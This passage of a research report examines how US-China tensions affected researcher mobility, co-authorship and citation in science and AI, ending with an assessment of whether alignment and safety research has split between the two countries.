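These counts don't show what caused the changes. The most thorough attempt to find out is a working paper on science as a whole, *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024; revised 2025). It examines how rising US-China tensions affected the movement of students, citations and scientists' output. It covers eleven broad fields, including computing, but gives no separate results for AI.

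The data on movement come from ORCID CVs. One dataset covers 129,223 people who started doctorates anywhere in the world between 2008 and 2019, and another covers 50,890 who finished a degree in the US in those years and soon took a job. The data match official American statistics for Chinese students who completed doctorates in 2012, with both showing a stay rate of 83%. The data on citations and output come from Dimensions, a large database of publications.

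They date the start of the tensions to 2016, when hostility to China became a theme of the American presidential campaign. Each comparison uses a difference-in-differences method, and the groups compared depend on the question. They used software to guess from names who was ethnically Chinese.

| Outcome | Affected group | Comparison group | Change from 2016 to 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering a US doctorate | Ethnically Chinese doctoral students | Other doctoral students | Down 3.5 percentage points, or 15% |
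| First job in the US after a US degree | Ethnically Chinese graduates | Other graduates | Down 3.6 points, or 4% |
| Citations by teams in China | References to US papers | References to UK papers | Down 1.4 points |
| Citations of Chinese papers | Papers by US teams | Papers by UK teams | No significant change |
| Output in China | Scientists who had relied on US research | Scientists who had relied on UK research | No significant change |
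| Output in the US | Ethnically Chinese scientists | Similar scientists of other ethnicities | Down 8% to 11% |

The 15% figure is the 3.5-point fall divided by the average US enrolment rate for all doctoral students in the sample, about 24%. It doesn't measure the percentage fall in Chinese students' own enrolment. The effect was larger, 5.7 points, for ethnically Chinese students from the highest-ranked universities. Many who avoided the US went to other English-speaking countries, where their enrolment rose by 2.2 points.

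Chinese teams' citations of American papers fell relative to their citations of British ones. The drop was steepest, at 3.2 points, for recent papers among the most cited 1% in their field. Flynn and colleagues take this as a sign that less American knowledge was reaching Chinese teams, since a change in citing habits alone should have affected old and new papers alike. American teams as a whole cited Chinese work as much as before, although teams with ethnically Chinese members cited it less.

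Scientists in China who had relied on American research kept up their output, at least until 2019. Ethnically Chinese scientists in the US, however, published 8% fewer papers than their matched colleagues, and 11% fewer in American journals. They were also 10% more likely to stop publishing altogether.

Flynn and colleagues argue that a chilling effect explains the declines better than formal rules do. The declines started in 2016, two years before the China Initiative, and they found no jump in visa refusals for Chinese students then. Enrolment also fell by 2.3 points among ethnically Chinese students who had never studied in China. Output fell about as much among scientists in the US with no Chinese co-authors, grants or past addresses as among those who had them. Even scientists with Chinese surnames and non-Chinese first names, many of whom were probably born in America, published less.

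The fall in enrolment also varied with local politics, appearing at universities in Republican-leaning states but not in Democratic-leaning ones. Only two universities supplied usable application records. At the one in a Republican-leaning state, Chinese applications fell by about a third relative to others, while the other saw no such drop. Visa officers and admissions committees can't have directly caused a fall in applications. In a 2021 survey that Flynn and colleagues cite, 50.7% of Chinese scientists in the US reported considerable fear of government surveillance, compared with 11.7% of non-Chinese scientists.

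This is persuasive evidence that something besides written rules kept people away, but the changes began a little early for the campaign to explain them easily. A student who began a doctorate in autumn 2016 had usually applied the previous winter, and many papers published that year reported work from 2015. The campaign had begun by then, but people would have had to react very quickly. The early start counts against visa rules as the cause, but it also leaves room for causes unrelated to American hostility. If more Chinese scientists trained in Britain, they may have cited British work more, which would widen the citation gap even if they read as many American papers as before.

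All the mobility data end with the 2019 cohorts, so they predate the pandemic, Proclamation 10043, the travel approvals for Chinese AI staff, and ChatGPT, which transformed the job market for AI researchers in both countries.

### What suspicion cost those who stayed

A researcher can also lose contact with China without moving. In August 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, began asking universities to investigate scientists' undisclosed foreign support. By July 2021 the inquiries had covered at least 214 scientists, and 90% of the cases involved China.

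*The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) looked for effects on the far larger number of scientists who had not been investigated. It compared 35,140 senior life scientists who had published with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 who had worked only with other foreigners. After 2018 the first group published 2.1% fewer papers in PubMed, the main index of medical research, and those papers drew 10.1% fewer citations. The gap had appeared by 2019, before the pandemic could explain it. It was wider in fields that depended more on NIH money and on Chinese partners, as one would expect if the investigations were the cause.

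Jia and colleagues also interviewed 12 scientists. Some described lost funding or difficulty finding students from China, and several said they were now reluctant to start new projects with Chinese institutions. Since projects take years to produce papers, the full effect may have appeared later. But these are life scientists, who often depend on large teams and a single government funder. Alignment researchers at companies don't need NIH money or a laboratory, so the effect on them is probably of a different size, though they may be similarly reluctant.

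Other scientists changed what they worked on. In *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) matched 6,926 US-based scientists who had published repeatedly with Chinese co-authors to 13,685 whose foreign collaborators were all from other countries. From 2019, the scientists with Chinese co-authors received 17.5% less federal funding a year. They also moved further from their usual topics, which Li and colleagues measured by comparing the journals each new paper cited with those the scientist had cited before. By the end of 2021, 8% of them had stopped publishing, compared with 5% of the comparison group.

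Scientists who switched topics received about as much federal money as comparable scientists without Chinese partners. But switching did not protect Asian scientists or people early in their careers, and switchers in politically sensitive fields such as nanotechnology and digital hardware lost even more. Departures were disproportionately common in engineering and computing, the broad category closest to AI. If AI safety researchers behave in the same way, some may have kept their jobs but dropped a subject they shared with Chinese colleagues, a change that would not appear in migration counts.

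### Hostility or better opportunities in China

A rival explanation is that Chinese researchers stay home because conditions there have improved. Chinese universities have climbed the international rankings, and The Economist reports that recruitment schemes offer returning scientists more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000) a year, plus grants and help with housing. The young returnees it interviewed complained of long hours and fierce competition, and some still rated American research higher, but on balance they preferred the jobs in China and being near their families. Sheehan and Zhuang say that few places in China offered research at the global frontier a decade ago, whereas several do now.

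Flynn and colleagues tested this explanation for the years up to 2019 and found little support for it. If better Chinese universities had been the cause, more students should have stayed in China for doctorates, but the researchers found no increase in enrolment there. The students who no longer came to the US went to other English-speaking countries instead. Indian graduates continued to stay in the US at the same or higher rates, so the American job market had not worsened for all foreigners. Enrolment also fell only in Republican-leaning states, which better Chinese universities can hardly explain.

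The balance between American hostility and China's pull probably shifted after 2019. The share of Chinese-educated NeurIPS authors who remained in China roughly doubled in six years, while China's AI industry grew enormously. If American hostility alone explained this, other Western countries should have gained the researchers America lost. According to Stan, the evidence from Carnegie China's ranking of employers is mixed. Singapore's two leading universities rose into the top 20, which is consistent with researchers going there instead of the US. But ETH Zurich and Oxford fell out of the top ranks, and Chinese universities took the first two places, which looks more like the effect of China's pull, or simply of its growing output of papers.

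Barriers also keep some researchers out of the US, regardless of the jobs available in China. In 2025 Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked about researchers' ties to institutions in China. Ma and Yang cite both job openings in China and tighter American visa rules. Nobody has yet repeated Flynn and colleagues' analysis of science before 2019 for AI after 2019, so any split between the two causes is a guess. The best guess is that opportunity in China now accounts for most of the change in AI, and that barriers and fear add to it, particularly for students who would otherwise have gone to the US.

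The two causes also differ in who is likely to stop moving. Better jobs in China may appeal to researchers at every level, while barriers most affect people without money, reputation or a helpful employer. *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) reports that Li, a researcher at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, expects founders and elite researchers to keep crossing borders while students and mid-career engineers do so less. China's travel approvals are evidence against this forecast, because they apply to those same founders and elite researchers.

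### Safety researchers

None of these datasets has separate figures for people who work on alignment or evaluation. The conference samples group all NeurIPS authors together, and the studies of tensions cover life science or all of science and engineering. The AI Index breaks down the people in Zeki's data by speciality, but the specialities it discusses include healthcare, computer vision and software engineering, not safety. Applying the general figures to safety researchers means assuming that they move as other AI researchers do.

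Safety researchers may choose employers for reasons other than pay, and a Chinese graduate who wants to test the most capable American models for dangerous behaviour can't easily find the same job in China.

Someone could track safety researchers' movements fairly easily by taking the OpenReview histories that Carnegie China used and selecting the researchers whose papers ETO's classifier marks as safety research. This would still omit company safety staff who don't publish, and too few researchers may have moved between the US and China in any one year to show a trend.

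## Co-authorship and citation across AI research as a whole

American and Chinese researchers wrote a growing number of AI papers together from the 1990s to at least 2021, and each country is still the other's largest foreign partner. But the two countries collaborate less than expected for their size, and that gap has widened. How united AI research looks therefore depends heavily on the measure. No figure in this section separates out safety papers, and several cover all of science.

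### How a count can rise while collaboration weakens

Each joint paper between two countries can be counted as a link with one end in each country. If there were 200,000 ends worldwide, with 40,000 in country A and 30,000 in country B, B would have 15% of the total. By chance alone, 15% of A's links would then be with B, which is 40,000 × 30,000 / 200,000 = 6,000 links. If the two countries actually had 5,000, their ratio of observed to expected collaboration would be 0.83.

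Now suppose all the totals double and the joint links grow to 7,500. The expected number becomes 80,000 × 60,000 / 400,000 = 12,000. The count has risen by 50%, but the ratio has fallen to 0.63.

Another common measure divides joint papers by everything the two countries publish, including papers with no foreign author. Suppose each country published 100,000 papers at first and 125,000 later:

| | Before | After | Change |
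|---|---|---|---|
| Joint papers | 5,000 | 7,500 | +50% |
| Joint papers expected by chance | 6,000 | 12,000 | +100% |
| Observed divided by expected | 0.83 | 0.63 | −25% |
| Joint papers per 100 that each country publishes | 5 | 6 | +20% |

By the last measure, the two countries now collaborate more closely than before. If each country's output had tripled instead, the same 7,500 joint papers would be only 2.5 per 100, and the two would seem to collaborate less closely.

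China's growth makes these differences large. Its share of the world's AI publications rose from under 5% in 2000 to nearly 36% in 2025, according to *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025). As China's share of the world's co-authorship links grows, so does the number of papers expected by chance between China and any other country. An American laboratory that writes the same number of papers with Chinese partners each year therefore falls further below that expected number.

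Much of China's growth has also been domestic. Wagner (2026), in *The Securitization of Science*, counted Chinese papers in all fields in Scopus, a large commercial index. The number with only Chinese authors rose from about 464,000 in 2018 to 1.08 million in 2025. The number with foreign co-authors rose from about 140,000 to 230,000, but their share fell from 23% to 18%. Wagner warns against reading the falling share as a withdrawal from international work, and the rise in papers with foreign co-authors supports that warning.

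Growing teams cause a similar confusion. A paper by nine researchers in the US and one in China counts as international, but only 9 of its 45 author pairs span the two countries. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, measured both the share of international papers and the share of international author pairs in 106,622 papers from leading AI conferences. In computer vision, the share of international papers kept rising and reached 40% in 2020–2024. But in most of the five subfields they studied, the share of international author pairs peaked in 2010–2014 and then declined.

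### A fuller model of chance

In the simple formula, a country can be randomly matched with itself as a foreign partner, which distorts the result for countries as large as the US and China. The formula also ignores how many different partners a country has. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) fixed both problems, using nearly two million AI papers published from 1990 to 2021.

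For each year, they recorded how many countries each country wrote papers with and how many joint papers it had in total. They then assigned a probability to every possible network of countries, choosing the most random probabilities (those with the highest Shannon entropy) that kept both figures correct on average for every country. They drew 500 random networks per year from these probabilities and took the average number of US-China papers across them as the expected number. They did the same for citations, adding together those in both directions.

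They express the gap between the real number and the expected one as a z-score:

z = (observed − expected) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the number varies across the random networks. Gallo and colleagues call a tie significant if its z-score is above 2, meaning that the two countries collaborate more than would be expected by chance.

Z-scores usually move further from zero as the number of links grows, so a field that has only grown can look as if it is splitting. In simple random matching, the standard deviation is roughly the square root of the expected number of links. For 6,000 expected links it is about 77, so the invented countries' shortfall of 1,000 gives a z-score of −13. If everything doubles, with 10,000 real links against 12,000 expected, the z-score becomes −18 even though the ratio is still 0.83.

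The model that Gallo and colleagues use largely avoids this. Its formula makes the standard deviation of a large link about as big as the expected number itself, so doubling everything barely changes the z-score. But this also makes real shortfalls look trivial. The invented countries would score only −0.17, and even two large countries with no joint papers would score about −1.

The excess variation arises because the model matches each country's totals only on average, so the United States may have far more joint papers than it really had in one random network and far fewer in the next. To correct for this, Gallo and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much of each link's variation comes from the two countries' fluctuating totals, then recalculated the z-scores using only the remaining variation. As a further check, they built random networks by repeatedly picking two joint papers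 and swapping the partners, which preserves every country's exact total.

All three versions show the same pattern for the US and China. Since 2008, no other pair of countries has written more AI papers together or cited each other more. But the expected numbers grew faster than the actual numbers, so the two countries diverged in both collaboration and citation from 2000 to 2021, and the divergence is stronger after the correction.

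This divergence amounts to fragmentation, but it is poor evidence that barriers are the cause. It began in the 2000s, long before the China Initiative or Proclamation 10043. Most of the largest producers of AI research also diverged from one another and grew closer to smaller countries. This includes the largest producers in the European Union, even though EU citizens can take a job in any member country. Part of the US-China divergence would therefore probably have happened without barriers, as many smaller countries started doing AI research and looked for partners.

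The citation figure combines both directions, so it cannot show which side cites the other less. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026) finds that, across science as a whole, China's tendency to cite American research far exceeds the reverse, and Americans show almost no tendency to cite Chinese work. Because Americans cited so little Chinese work to begin with, a fall in the combined figure may come mostly from Chinese authors, whose citations of American papers were already declining before 2020.

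### Countries tied to one pole or both

A split between the US and China would matter less if other countries kept close research ties with both, because a method developed in California could still reach Beijing through Toronto or Paris. From 2017 to 2021, the United States had significant ties with 46 countries across several continents, while China had them with only 17, mostly neighbours or long-standing partners such as Vietnam and Pakistan.

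Gallo and colleagues also sorted the 30 most productive countries by whether they had moved towards or away from each of the two since 2000. The answer for many of them depends on the model of chance:

| Countries | Main model | Partner-swapping model |
|---|---|---|
| UK, Germany | Towards the US, away from China | Same |
| India, Poland, South Korea, Taiwan | Towards China, away from the US | Same |
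| France, Israel, Netherlands | Towards both | Towards only one |
| Canada, Italy, Japan | Towards both | Towards neither |
| Australia, Spain | Towards China | Towards neither |

In the partner-swapping model, no country moves towards both sides. Gallo and colleagues reasonably trust their main model more, because the swapping may need an impossibly large number of swaps to make the networks truly random. Still, the main model's finding of six bridge countries is uncertain, and a government should be wary of relying on those countries to keep the two sides in contact. The results for the UK and Germany are much firmer, and suggest that the UK, the home of UK AISI, has been moving away from Chinese AI research for some time.

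The table shows the direction in which collaboration is changing, not its level. India has moved away from the United States but still collaborates with it more than chance predicts. A country's ties to both sides also do not prove that knowledge passes between them through that country. A French university might have one group that works with Stanford and another that works with Tsinghua, and the two groups might never talk.

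This study covers AI papers only through 2021, so it misses the boom that followed ChatGPT, and its last two years fall in the pandemic.

### Counts since 2019

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) follow AI collaboration up to 2025, using 1.4 million papers from the Web of Science, another large index. They divide the period into four phases:

| Years | Phase |
|---|---|
| 2000–2009 | A single network led by the West |
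| 2010–2016 | China's rise as a second centre |
| 2017–2021 | Peak collaboration despite political strain |
| 2022–2025 | "Strategic bifurcation" |

Zhang and colleagues argue that politics and industrial strategy increasingly shape who works with whom. The dates of the network's phases are consistent with that, but they are not enough to separate the effect of visa rules from the effects of the pandemic or China's own growth.

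The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, gives an earlier date. According to The Strategist's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* (2025), joint US-China papers peaked in 2019 and have declined since. ASPI also calculates the intensity of collaboration, using essentially the same measure as the last row of the table of invented countries. It divides the number of joint papers by the square root of the product of the two countries' outputs, and gives a paper less weight if it also has authors from other countries. By that measure, US-China collaboration is moving back toward its 2005 level.

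ASPI attributes the downturn to policies that Western governments have adopted since the late 2010s, and notes that it coincided with the China Initiative. ASPI's intensity measure only weakly supports this, because growth in China's domestic research lowers it automatically. The fall in the weighted number of joint papers is better evidence, because new partners elsewhere can lower a ratio but don't by themselves reduce the number of joint papers. However, the pandemic began within a year of the peak and would have reduced joint work under any policy.

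Funding for joint projects with China has fallen sharply in some allied countries. The Strategist reports that the Australian Research Council's funding for projects with partners in China fell from A$90 million in 2019 to A$33 million in 2024. The UK's national funder spent £112 million on joint projects with China in 2016 and about £400,000 in 2022. British collaboration with China has only levelled off since 2021, which suggests that many researchers continue without a dedicated grant.

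US-China collaboration seems to have held up better in AI than in the rest of the 74 technologies ASPI covers. Japanese government analysts found that joint US-China papers in all fields fell by 5% in 2021, while ETO found that joint AI papers rose by about 3% that year. Stanford's AI Index for 2023, which Li, Jin and colleagues quote, has similar figures. Joint AI papers roughly quadrupled from 2010 to 2021, but the last year's growth of 2.1% was the smallest of the period. This pattern fits the phases of Zhang and colleagues, with the turn in AI coming perhaps two years later than in ASPI's 74 technologies taken together.

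There is less evidence for the years after 2021. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025), which summarises an analysis by the company Digital Science, reports that China was still the top foreign collaborator of the US, the UK and the EU in AI research in data running to 2024. But China produces so much AI research that it could hold first place even if each foreign laboratory worked with it less.

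In the most recent count, from WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI*, 141 of the 5,290 papers at NeurIPS 2025 had authors at both American and Chinese institutions, compared with 134 of 4,497 the year before. The number of joint papers rose by 5%, but their share fell from 3.0% to 2.7%. With so few joint papers, that fall could easily be due to chance.

A steady share of joint papers is roughly what one would expect if the two countries' willingness to work together had not changed. According to the talent tracker and The Economist, China's share of NeurIPS authors rose between 2022 and 2025 while the American share fell. The product of the two shares was about 0.12 in both years, so if authors paired up at random, the percentage of joint papers would be about the same in both. WIRED's count therefore shows no sudden break in collaboration at the top of the field.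 It also shows that joint papers are rare, even though most authors at the conference work in one of the two countries.

An AI coding tool did much of the counting by searching the papers for institution names, and the journalist checked as many results as possible by hand. Such a search could easily label a Microsoft researcher in Beijing as American. The papers also predate the 2026 dispute over sanctions, so the next count may differ.

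Machine learning may be more divided than the rest of AI. At the conferences that Li, Jin and colleagues studied, collaboration between the US and China made up about 12.4% of all international collaboration in 2020–2024, more than any other pair. In machine learning it was only about 8%, below the figures for the UK and Germany. They suspect worsening relations between the two governments are the cause, but did not test this.

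Wagner found that from 2018 the foreign share of Chinese papers fell by 3 to 6 percentage points in computer science, engineering and similar fields with military uses, and by 8 to 24 points in fields such as nursing and psychology. If barriers were the main influence, one would expect the larger falls in the sensitive fields. Wagner concludes that researchers put up with the extra trouble where the work was most valuable to them.

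However, Wagner counts foreign partners of every nationality. According to The Strategist, American scientists took part in nearly half of China's international collaborations in 2016 and in slightly more than a quarter by 2025. Saudi Arabia rose from 46th to eighth among China's partners by intensity. Chinese computer scientists could therefore have kept up their foreign collaboration while replacing Americans with others. That would be a loss for the spread of knowledge between the blocs, but it would not show up in a total for all foreign partners.

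Some of the apparent decline in joint papers on sensitive subjects may also be a change in wording. In samples of several thousand computer-science papers, Wagner found that authors in China used fewer security-related words in titles and abstracts after 2018, while their use rose worldwide. ASPI finds papers with search terms, so it could miss joint papers that avoid words that sound military. Wagner's result is preliminary, and nobody has measured how much this change in wording affects ASPI's figures.

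The databases also define AI research differently. Zhang and colleagues' dataset has 1.4 million papers over 26 years, while another study's, drawn from the now-discontinued Microsoft Academic Graph, has 5.4 million over a shorter period. Broader definitions include more routine applications of AI, and trends in those papers are weak evidence about the few thousand people who build or test advanced models.

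### Whether joint papers are better

AlShebli, Memon and colleagues (2024) used that larger dataset in *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*. They assigned each paper to the country of its last author, who usually heads the laboratory, and measured impact by citations in the first two years. They compared American-led papers with and without a Chinese co-author, matching them on year, team size and the last author's institution. They compared Chinese-led papers with and without an American co-author in the same way.

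Chinese-led papers with American co-authors drew more citations than those without throughout 2000–2021. For American-led papers, Chinese co-authors made no difference to citations in the first decade but brought a significant gain in the last five years. The citation advantage was larger in AI than in any of the seven other areas of computer science studied.

These comparisons don't prove that collaboration improves research, because researchers choose their partners and projects. Someone with a promising idea can more easily recruit a strong colleague abroad, and may put more effort into the paper. Matching papers by institution also ignores differences between researchers at the same university, such as Berkeley. AlShebli and colleagues therefore compared papers by the same last author as well, and still found an advantage. This controls for differences between laboratory heads, but a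 professor may still save the best projects for foreign partners.

A joint paper may also have more readers because colleagues in two countries know its authors. AlShebli and colleagues tried to exclude this effect by ignoring citations from the country that led the paper. But for an American-led paper, this method still counts all the Chinese citations, which are the ones a Chinese co-author is most likely to attract.

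Joint papers more often appeared at the five leading AI conferences, which is a better sign of quality because reviewers there do not see the authors' names. Fame or connections are therefore unlikely to explain the whole advantage, though stronger researchers may have been more likely to collaborate.

American-led papers gained the largest citation advantage from co-authors in China, but Chinese-led papers gained more from partners in India, South Korea, Australia, the UK and Canada than from Americans. AlShebli and colleagues cautiously infer that the US might lose more than China if the two stopped working together. If the advantage comes mostly from selection, both would lose less than the citation figures suggest.

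The same study links joint papers to movement more directly than most. AI scientists who had moved from the United States to China wrote 54% of their later papers with US-based co-authors, compared with 3% for similar colleagues in China who had not moved. Those who had moved from China to the United States wrote 42% of theirs with China-based co-authors, compared with 1.5% for similar colleagues in the United States who had not moved. People who move already have contacts, so part of the gap would exist even if they had not moved, and some of the early papers come from projects that began before the move.

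Scientists who move between the US and China keep writing papers across the two countries for years. Ten years after moving to China, scientists still wrote about 36% of their papers with colleagues in the US, down from 57% at first. Among those who had moved to the US, the share written with colleagues in China rose from 45% to 51%. Today's joint papers therefore depend partly on moves made a decade ago. If fewer students cross the Pacific now, the number of joint papers may stay steady for years before it falls, so WIRED's steady count is weak evidence that the current barriers aren't reducing collaboration.

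### Russia after 2022

Russian science is a useful comparison because the political break with Russia was much sharper than the one with China. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the European Commission suspended Russian public bodies from the EU's research programmes and stopped paying them. This comparison covers all of science, not just AI.

*Bilateral and multilateral international scientific collaboration of EU member states* (Hladchenko, 2026) measures collaboration relative to the level predicted by the countries' total outputs, where 1 means as much as expected. On papers involving several countries, collaboration with Russia declined, but in 2024 it was still above 1 for the 14 older EU members and about 2.5 for the 13 newer ones. On papers between Russia and a single older member, it was below 1. Papers between Russia and a single newer member rose to twice the expected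 level in one database but fell slightly in another.

These values come from trends that Hladchenko fitted across 2013–2024, which could hide a sudden drop in 2022. But *Evolution of bilateral and multilateral collaboration of EU-14 countries across disciplines, 2010-2024* (2026) compares 2021 with 2024 for nine of the older members and also finds little change overall. The rate of multi-country collaboration with Russia fell from 16.9% to 14.8% in physics and astronomy and rose slightly in medicine.

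Ding (2026), in *Frontlines and faultlines*, followed scientists who stayed in Russia and found that their mix of international partners changed. Western and Northern Europe's share of their international collaboration fell from 41% in 2013 to 35% in 2021 and 30% in 2023. The share of East and Southeast Asia, mainly China, more than doubled over the decade, to 12.6%. The shift began long before the strictest restrictions, as it did between the US and China.

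The resilience is partly due to delay, since papers from old projects appear years after the funding ends. Hladchenko suggests that Russians also stayed in large multi-country projects without EU funding. AI papers usually have small teams and appear quickly, so a break in collaboration would probably show up sooner. Europe may soon test this, because the European Commission announced at the end of 2025 that it would exclude Chinese universities from roughly half of its main research programme, including the part for digital technologies.

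## Whether alignment and evaluation research has split

Nobody appears to have measured whether American and Chinese research on alignment and evaluation is splitting. There are counts of safety papers by country, data up to 2022 on American safety authors' foreign collaborators, and studies of related subjects. Together, these rule out a complete split as of 2022, but they don't show whether the two countries' research has become more separate.

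### How much safety research each country publishes

The largest counts come from ETO, which attributes an article to a country if at least one author works at an organisation there.

| AI safety articles, 2019–2024 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 11,829 | 6,772 |
| Growth over the period | 66% | 365% |
| Share of the world's safety articles | 21% | 12% |
| Citations per article | 48.1 | 35.5 |
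| Articles among the most cited 10% | 1,643 | 916 |
| Share of the most cited 10% | 30% | 16% |

American articles have more citations on average, partly because Chinese output has grown so fast that more of it is recent and has had less time to be cited. For a fairer comparison, ETO picks the most cited 10% of articles separately for each year. About 13.9% of American articles and 13.5% of Chinese ones are in that group. Tsinghua University has 145 articles in it, more than any other organisation, ahead of Carnegie Mellon with 126. ETO's table does not show who cites these articles, and Chinese authors' strong habit of citing one another could account for part of China's total.

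The figures are estimates that depend on ETO's broad definition of safety, and they change between releases. ETO's earlier analysis, *Still a drop in the bucket*, put the American share at 30% of about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, or roughly 13,500. The newer count, for 2019 to 2024, is about 1,700 lower, even though American output was growing. ETO probably changed its data or its classifier, so comparing the two releases does not give a reliable trend.

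According to ETO's *Documentation*, an article qualifies if it has an English title or abstract, even if the text is in Chinese. ETO has few articles written in Chinese, though, because Chinese policies have made the data hard to obtain. The missing articles are probably mostly by all-Chinese teams, since teams with an American co-author have a good reason to write in English. If so, ETO's database understates China's output and overstates the share of it that involves foreigners.

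Narrower definitions give much smaller totals. ETO's percentages imply about 56,000 safety articles worldwide over six years. A 2026 classification of all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026, and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025) found 2,328 safety papers, or 4.2%. An AI model sorted the papers by title and abstract. It put fairness, truthfulness and general reliability, which all overlap with what ETO includes, in separate categories. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, but the classification has no breakdown by country, so it doesn't show where the growth occurred.

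Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a similar method on 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 2,182 were about safety, including 1,282 from 2025. Silva had a second AI model repeat the classification on a sample. The two models nearly always agreed on whether a paper belonged to safety or ethics at all, but much less often on whether that concern was one of the paper's main aims, which decided whether it stayed in the final count. The total therefore depends on judgement calls about borderline papers, even with a strict definition.

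Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that studies AI safety, counts Chinese papers on frontier safety (the safety of the most advanced models). *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) reports nearly 15 such papers a month over the previous six months, with 11 research groups writing a substantial share of them. ETO's figures average 94 Chinese safety articles a month across 2019–2024, a difference so large that the two organisations are in effect describing different fields.

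Concordia AI's count has since risen to about 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Single months are unreliable for estimating a growth rate because researchers tend to post papers around conference deadlines. But Concordia AI and ETO both find rapid growth, so Chinese safety research has almost certainly expanded a great deal under the present barriers. The field could still be isolated, since paper counts do not show whether anyone abroad took part.

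### Joint safety papers

Bucknall and colleagues published the only data series on joint safety papers found so far. It shows that China became American safety authors' largest foreign partner in 2017 and was still the largest in 2022. They left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so the series covers less than three years under Proclamation 10043 and almost none of the period since ChatGPT's release.

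As in AI generally, China ranks first partly because of its size. ETO counts 2.7 times as many Chinese safety articles as British ones, so if Americans were equally willing to work with either country, they would write about 2.7 times as many papers with Chinese partners as with British ones.

ETO's growth rates show how many joint papers it would take to keep up. For ASPI's intensity measure to stay level, joint papers must grow as fast as the square root of the product of the two countries' outputs. From 2019 to 2024 American output grew by a factor of 1.66 and Chinese output by 4.65:

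√(1.66 × 4.65) ≈ 2.8

Joint safety papers would therefore have had to almost triple in five years to keep pace. In AI as a whole, joint papers were growing by only 2% to 3% a year by 2021. Unless the trend in safety was very different, collaboration probably fell relative to the size of the two research communities, though the growth of China's own community could alone explain that.

ETO's main tables cannot settle whether alignment and evaluation research has split, because they do not show how many papers have authors in both the United States and China. A paper by one author in Texas and one in Beijing counts once for each country. Subtracting the number of distinct papers from the sum of the two countries' totals would give the number of joint papers, but the tables do not include the number of distinct papers. ETO has a separate tool for collaboration between countries, so someone could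 probably extend the series by Bucknall and colleagues with little work.

Anyone who does so will have to watch for the mislabelling that could also affect WIRED's count. ETO lists Microsoft, which published 326 safety articles in the period, as an American company, though it has had a laboratory in Beijing since 1998.

### A neighbouring field

Research on bias in AI systems has the kind of country data that alignment research lacks. *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) counts the joint papers between each pair of countries in a set of 692 papers on bias, nearly all from 2015 onwards. ETO's definition of safety includes this research, but the narrower conference classifications mostly exclude it.

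| Partner country | Its papers on AI bias | Joint papers with the US | Joint papers as a share of its total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 79 | 29 | 37% |
| Germany | 60 | 14 | 23% |
| China | 60 | 13 | 22% |

American authors contributed to 389 of the papers. Chinese and German researchers contributed to the same number of papers as each other and wrote almost the same number with Americans, which suggests that politics had not already cut Chinese researchers off. British researchers wrote a considerably larger share of their papers with Americans. The difference between the British and Chinese shares falls just short of conventional statistical significance, so it may be partly due to chance, and a common language could explain much of the rest.

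Shrestha and colleagues give one total for the whole period, so their figures cannot show whether joint work rose or fell as barriers went up. They drew mainly on English-language databases, which probably had the same effect as in ETO's data. Subject matter also complicates the comparison, because two countries that specialise in different problems will write fewer papers together even if travel between them is easy. Chinese institutions account for about 19% of contributions on language models but only 1.5% on general methods for fairness, which is the largest area and the one Americans dominate most.

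### Who cites whom

There seems to be no published study of how often American and Chinese researchers cite each other's alignment or evaluation papers. The closest study, *One Venue, Two Conferences* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2022), covers machine learning in general. It traces the references in NeurIPS papers from 2012 to 2021 and sorts the citing and cited papers by region.

Zhao and colleagues compared each region's share of citations with its share of the papers in their sample. American papers made up 60% of the sample but 34% of Chinese papers' citations. Chinese papers made up 34% of the sample but 9% of American papers' citations. This comparison probably exaggerates the divide, because the references include older work from outside NeurIPS, which Zhao and colleagues acknowledge is less likely to be Chinese.

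Comparing the two groups of citing papers with each other avoids most of this problem, because both groups chose from roughly the same past literature:

| Citing papers | Citations to American papers | Citations to Chinese papers | American citations per Chinese citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 41% | 9% | 4.6 |
| Chinese | 34% | 21% | 1.6 |

The ratio of 4.6 to 1.6 is about 2.8. It would be 1 if neither side favoured its own work and both studied the same topics. So there was a clear but uneven divide at NeurIPS before 2022, with Chinese authors citing American papers more than they cited Chinese ones, and American authors rarely citing Chinese papers.

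The sample does not represent the whole conference well. Zhao and colleagues kept 1,792 of 9,460 papers. They lost 4,038 because AMiner, the Chinese database they used to look up institutions, had no record of the authors, and they suspect that the remaining papers overrepresent China. They also removed all papers with authors in more than one region, and they excluded the laboratories of large multinational companies because the records seldom show which office an author works in. The figure of 2.8 therefore mainly describes university papers whose authors all worked in one region. It leaves out people at those companies and on cross-region papers, who are among the most likely to know work from both sides.

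Some of the divide also reflects different interests. For instance, tracking people through video is a popular topic in China, while criticism of the misuse of biometric data has led North American researchers to avoid it. Something similar could happen in safety research. Silva found that 35% of conference safety papers are on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and 19% are on red-teaming, attacking a model to find its weaknesses. If American researchers concentrated on interpretability and Chinese researchers on red-teaming, they would cite each other little even if they all read everything relevant to their own work.

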